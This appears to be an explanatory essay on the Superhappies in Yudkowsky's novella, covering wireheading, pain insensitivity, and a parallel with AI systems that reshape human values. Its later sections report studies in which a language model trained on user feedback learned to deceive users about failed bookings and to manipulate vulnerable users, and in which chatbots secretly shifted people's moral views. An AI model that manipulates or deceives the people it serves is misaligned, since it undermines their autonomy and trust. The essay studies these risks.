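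Pearce's plan has a similar aim to the Superhappies' offer but differs on the use of force. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he asks what right anyone would have to make others suffer once suffering becomes optional. This supports letting people give up pain, but it doesn't justify the Superhappies in taking pain from those who want to keep it. Pearce is less clear about future generations. He expects societies that have ended aging to regulate births and plan children carefully, and those children would have no say in how happy they were made. He also concedes that botched engineering might make things worse.

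### Are the Superhappies wireheads?

When Akon wonders whether humanity went wrong, the Confessor asks whether he would prefer a life free of pain and sorrow, "having sex all day long". Akon says not really, and the Confessor tells him that his answer settles the question. The Confessor's description makes the offer sound like wireheading, which means producing pleasure directly, without the things in the world that normally cause it.

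The usual complaint about wireheads is that they lose interest in everything but pleasure. All The Tropes argues that this doesn't apply to the Superhappies, who have friends, make new things and came to the nova to explore. It adapts John Stuart Mill's comparison of a dissatisfied Socrates with a satisfied pig, arguing that the Superhappies are more like a satisfied Archimedes and that it's much harder to say why anyone should prefer to be the dissatisfied Socrates. The Superhappies also value truth, get their greatest pleasure from sharing thoughts with one another, and noticed the Babyeater children, which a true wirehead wouldn't have done.

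Parts of the story point the other way. The distressed crew go to a "Pleasuring Center for reward". Lady 3rd will accept more complex pleasures only if the total doesn't fall much, as though the amount of pleasure mattered more than its source. She also mentions that some of her ancestors gave up happiness to become better at helping others, and that their fellows forcibly returned them to normal. So the Superhappies aren't free to give up happiness, even for a good reason.

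The image of the wirehead comes from experiments on rats. In *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain*, James Olds and Peter Milner (1954) describe implanting electrodes in rats and giving each one a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with electrodes in certain regions pressed the lever repeatedly, and largely stopped when the researchers cut the current. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, rats with the best placements press up to 10,000 times an hour and will cross an electrified grid to reach the lever.

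In the popular version, which All The Tropes repeats with a note that it has no citation, the rats press the lever until they die. In the closest experiment, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) fed rats for only one hour a day and, during that hour, also gave them a second lever for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the stimulation over food and would have starved. It is remarkable that they gave up their only chance to eat each day, but a rat that always has food faces an easier choice because it can eat later.

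Later work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues casts doubt on whether the rats were in ecstasy. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can use their faces to judge how much they like a taste. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer wanted food and wouldn't seek it or eat it, but still liked sugar and licked their lips when they tasted it.

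An animal can also want something more without liking it more. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) made rats eat eagerly by stimulating the hypothalamus, but the rats' faces showed no extra liking for the food and, if anything, some disgust. An animal that presses a lever thousands of times may therefore be acting from craving rather than pleasure.

Pearce describes the distinction between wanting and liking, but he also writes that wirehead pleasure never fades. Frantic pressing for more stimulation is poor evidence for that, because it may show wanting rather than liking. The contrast he reports between two drugs is more telling. Animals with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, while those with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing but take the drug, and they die within a month. Anyone designing a happier mind would need to know whether they were increasing wanting or liking. The Superhappies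 show little sign of compulsion, since they can leave their pleasures to negotiate, fight and cross the galaxy.

### One woman who feels little pain

The life of Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, comes somewhat close to what the Superhappies propose. She needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) described her anonymously in *Microdeletion in a FAAH Pseudogene Identified in a Patient with High Anandamide Concentrations and Pain Insensitivity*. She was 66 and had often cut or burned herself without feeling it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The researchers found two genetic changes that weaken an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also reported frequent memory lapses.

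Cameron had a career and a family, so a person can feel little pain or anxiety and still live a recognizably human life. We can't tell from her case how often this would turn out well, because Habib and colleagues would never have studied someone with the same genes who died young from an unnoticed injury. Cameron has also lived among people who feel pain normally and who design stoves and stairs with pain in mind.

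A single case also cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. *A World Without Pain* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes a description of Cameron's father, who woke his children with tea, a carrot from the garden and a poem, and skipped to school with her, hand in hand. A childhood like that might make many people cheerful. One participant argued that joy and empathy are no less precious without pain to contrast with them. Cameron's life is consistent with that, although she has presumably known other kinds of loss.

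### One repair after another

Pearce opens *Wirehead Hedonism* with the Dalai Lama's remark that he would be the first patient for an electrode that removed negative emotions, if it carried no risk and left his intelligence and critical mind unimpaired. The reader who predicted that each repair to the human mind would require another doubted that anyone could meet those conditions. This reader argued that without shame and guilt, people would lose much of what restrains them from harming others, so the Superhappies would have to remove aggression too, which would upset something else. The reader thought the novella makes the offer look too attractive by leaving out these effects, and suggested extending the Normal Ending to show them. A commenter under *Three Worlds Decide* also thought it hard to change one human characteristic without changing the whole person.

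The medical evidence only partly supports this. The children in Pakistan felt no bodily pain, but their troubles came from their injuries, and their personalities did not gradually collapse. Cameron also lacks most anxiety, and the added drawback seems to be some forgetfulness. But neither case involves a person without guilt or heartbreak, and the reader expects the trouble to begin with the loss of those feelings.

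In the story, the Superhappies are also extremely good at this kind of work. They think so much faster than humans that three weeks spent on the Babyeaters would give them the equivalent of most of a year to study humanity. With that much skill and time, they could probably take away the pain of a burn without the mistakes a human surgeon might make, and leave the rest of the person alone.

Skill helps less with embarrassment and love, because when a change to one feeling alters another, someone has to decide whether the new state is damage to repair or an improvement to keep. A Superhappy engineer might judge a person who no longer minds losing a lover to be healthy, while the person's old friends might think most of the damage still needed repair.

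## How close is the parallel with an AI that reshapes human values?

A Superhappy engineer who altered people's feelings would also alter the people who had to judge the result. Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. The Superhappies are aliens, and the parallel with AI came from readers. One commenter under part 5 worried about how many others would have let the Superhappies "escape the box", as though they were a dangerous AI talking its way out of confinement.

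Another commenter linked the story to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The commenter reasoned, without liking the conclusion, that people who don't expect human values to converge under such an AI would have a motive to exterminate their moral opponents before the AI became strong enough to stop them.

### Predicting what people want, or changing it

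Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it would act only to the extent that most people's wishes, worked out this way, agree.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It's in box B, so a friend who hands him box B is giving him what he would have asked for if he had known. If the friend instead gives him the empty box and alters his brain so that he loves empty boxes, Fred also ends up pleased, but he never gets what he wanted.

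This distinction is less clear in harder cases, because Yudkowsky also wants the AI to consider who people wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as something Fred wants, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The AI is then consulting an imaginary, altered Fred, but the real Fred's hopes determine the alteration, whereas Lady 3rd would alter humans according to Superhappy hopes. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't rule out the possibility that humans who knew more might still choose to give up embarrassment or even pain.

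Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be cautious about acting on wishes that people don't yet recognize as their own. It should listen carefully for "no" and require much stronger evidence before taking a "yes" as permission to do something specific. Abolishing pain is very specific, and Lady 3rd's only evidence that humans would agree to it comes from one tired captain.

Yudkowsky had worried about something like the Superhappies' offer five years before he wrote the story. His 2004 essay mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. He thought humanity's future would be lost in such a world. But he thought this failure was unlikely, because he expected careless AI designers to kill everyone instead.

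### How much one missing value could cost

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile*, an essay he posted just before the novella, that a future missing a single human value could lose nearly all its worth. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without caring whether it did either, which is close to wireheading.

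He adds that only some losses would be this bad, so the argument doesn't show that losing pain would be one of them. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He suggests that humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. The Superhappies clearly have sympathy and consciousness, and they're curious enough to investigate a nova. By this standard, a future shaped by them would probably be worth a lot, which makes the destruction of Huygens harder to defend.

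The argument is more worrying when applied to AI, because the Superhappies at least evolved as social creatures who care about one another, while an AI might have no sympathy at all.

### Raising the score by changing the judges

Suppose engineers build an optimizer, a system that steers the world towards outcomes with high scores, and use people's satisfaction with their lives as the score. Things could then go wrong as follows:

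1. The system looks for whatever raises the score.
2. It can raise the score by improving people's lives, for example by curing a disease.
3. It can also raise the score by changing people so that they rate their lives more highly.
4. If changing people is cheaper or raises the score further, the system changes people.

Nobody has to intend this, and the system needs no ill will. Some invented ratings show how it works.

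| Who is judging | Current life | Altered life |
|---|---|---|
| People with their present values | 6 | 3 |
| People with altered values | 2 | 9 |

People now rate their lives 6. After the change they would rate them 9, so the optimizer makes the change and records a gain of 3. It gets that figure by subtracting a rating based on their present values from one based on their altered values. When the same values are used for both ratings, the table shows a loss of 3 by their present values and a gain of 7 by their altered values.

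*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. Standard methods give an AI a fixed reward function, a rule that rates what happens after each action. In the paper's model, the person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the AI does.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first batch at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later batch at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have much the same incentive.

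Making the AI plan less far ahead would save Bob, but it wouldn't remove every bad incentive. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it.

### Whose ratings should count?

If people's present values decide, they reject the altered life, because 3 is less than 6. This would protect humanity from the Superhappies, but it would also preserve people's mistakes. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the engineers recorded his preferences, the AI would try to keep him that way. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about whole societies, that people today may be doing something their descendants will find as shocking as slavery.

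Fixing the reward function in advance doesn't prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he was miserable.

If people decide by their altered values, they accept, because 9 is more than 2. But this standard permits any change that makes people approve of it afterwards. In the Normal Ending, Akon expects the survivors to regret not having eaten the dead children. That regret would be a sincere endorsement of baby-eating, but it could hardly justify what the Superhappies did, because they would have produced it.

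If a change must be acceptable under both a person's present values and their later ones, people stay as they are, since the change conflicts with their present values. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version in which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test and is often the only option that does. The rule also takes into account only the person whose values might change, so applying it to a Babyeater parent would leave the children to die.

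The table could also describe a smoker who dreads quitting but would be delighted to have quit. Most people would want the smoker to get some help, yet the ratings are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make the same point, that a different story with the same mathematics can make an influence look desirable. So we can't tell from the ratings alone who should decide. Carroll and colleagues describe coherent extrapolated volition as a way of choosing one set of values as the correct one. This works well if the choice is right, but somebody still has to make it.

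### What AI systems have done so far

Researchers have watched part of this mechanism develop in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. It learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, and to encourage drug use when users wanted it to. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. But it was winning approval only within single conversations, and the simulated users had no lasting values to change.

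A more recent experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

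| Average rating of how immoral the act was | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

These shifts are modest but they lasted. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, which could explain the shifts. The average rating stayed steady with the neutral chatbot, but high and low ratings could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, since they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. That's indirect evidence at best, because people can notice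 an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

Evidence from ordinary use is less alarming about how often this happens, but it supports the worry about approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to make value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead the user to act against their values. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user cared about. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

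However, users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, and one recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what users did afterwards. But a company that trained its chatbot on immediate approval could easily reward conversations that users would later regret.

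An AI could also hold people's values in place. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what the assistants have learned. Suppose a person's position on some question has moved from 4 to 10, but the assistant's record still has it at 4. If the assistant closes a fifth of the gap, the person moves back to 8.8. If the record updates by a tenth of the same gap, it rises only to 4.6, so the next pull is backwards too. People in the simulation keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when the world has changed and the views they share no longer fit it. The researchers assumed this pull, so the simulation shows what would follow from it but doesn't measure how strong it is in real life.

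### Where the parallel fails

The Superhappies announce their plan, do not lie about it, offer compensation and agree to change themselves. None of this is true of a recommender system that gradually makes its users angrier because angry people click more, and its designers may not know it is happening. The Superhappies' openness makes the problem look easier in the novella than it is. The crew can destroy Huygens only because Lady 3rd has told them what she intends, while people whose values shift slightly every month may never think to refuse.

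Some readers thought the Superhappies were less open than they seem. A commenter under part 5 pointed out that the Superhappies used live video and speeches well chosen to stir emotion, and that their speed forced Akon to answer before he could take everything in. The commenter came close to saying they had hacked his mind. If so, they did it without lying, and an honest AI might do the same.

The Superhappies also have a different motive. The satisfaction optimizer is optimizing for high ratings from humans, whereas the Superhappies want human pain to end whether or not humans thank them. For them, changing the judge would mean editing their own empathy so that human pain no longer bothered them, but they prefer to change humans.

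Today's chatbots also can't force change on people as the Superhappies can. A user can close the window, and a half-point shift on a nine-point scale is far smaller than losing the capacity for heartbreak.

### Which influences are legitimate?

Teachers, friends and novels change people's values all the time, and few people would want to stop them. AI can also have welcome effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on LessWrong, that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

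One way to tell them apart is to limit the amount of change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is too conservative to require every set of values to agree. They would instead compare how a person's preferences develop with and without the AI, and cap both the total difference and how fast it grows. They would also require the person to endorse the result. That endorsement comes from the altered person, so it has the same flaw as any approval given after a change, but the cap limits how far an AI could go to manufacture it.

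The cap depends on what the AI's influence is measured against. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest the comparison might be a human tutor. They concede that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, because the cap would then protect the addiction.

Ammann judges a change in values by how far people direct it themselves. Taking up an unfamiliar kind of music easily passes this test if the person listens critically and can stop at any time, while the Superhappies' alteration of humans against their will clearly fails. But a commenter described someone who signs a legal agreement restricting what their future self may do, and later objects to it. The person chose both to sign and to object, so self-direction doesn't settle which decision should count.

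The test works least well for children, who direct very little of their own upbringing. Parents give them values long before they can agree to any, and most people consider this legitimate.
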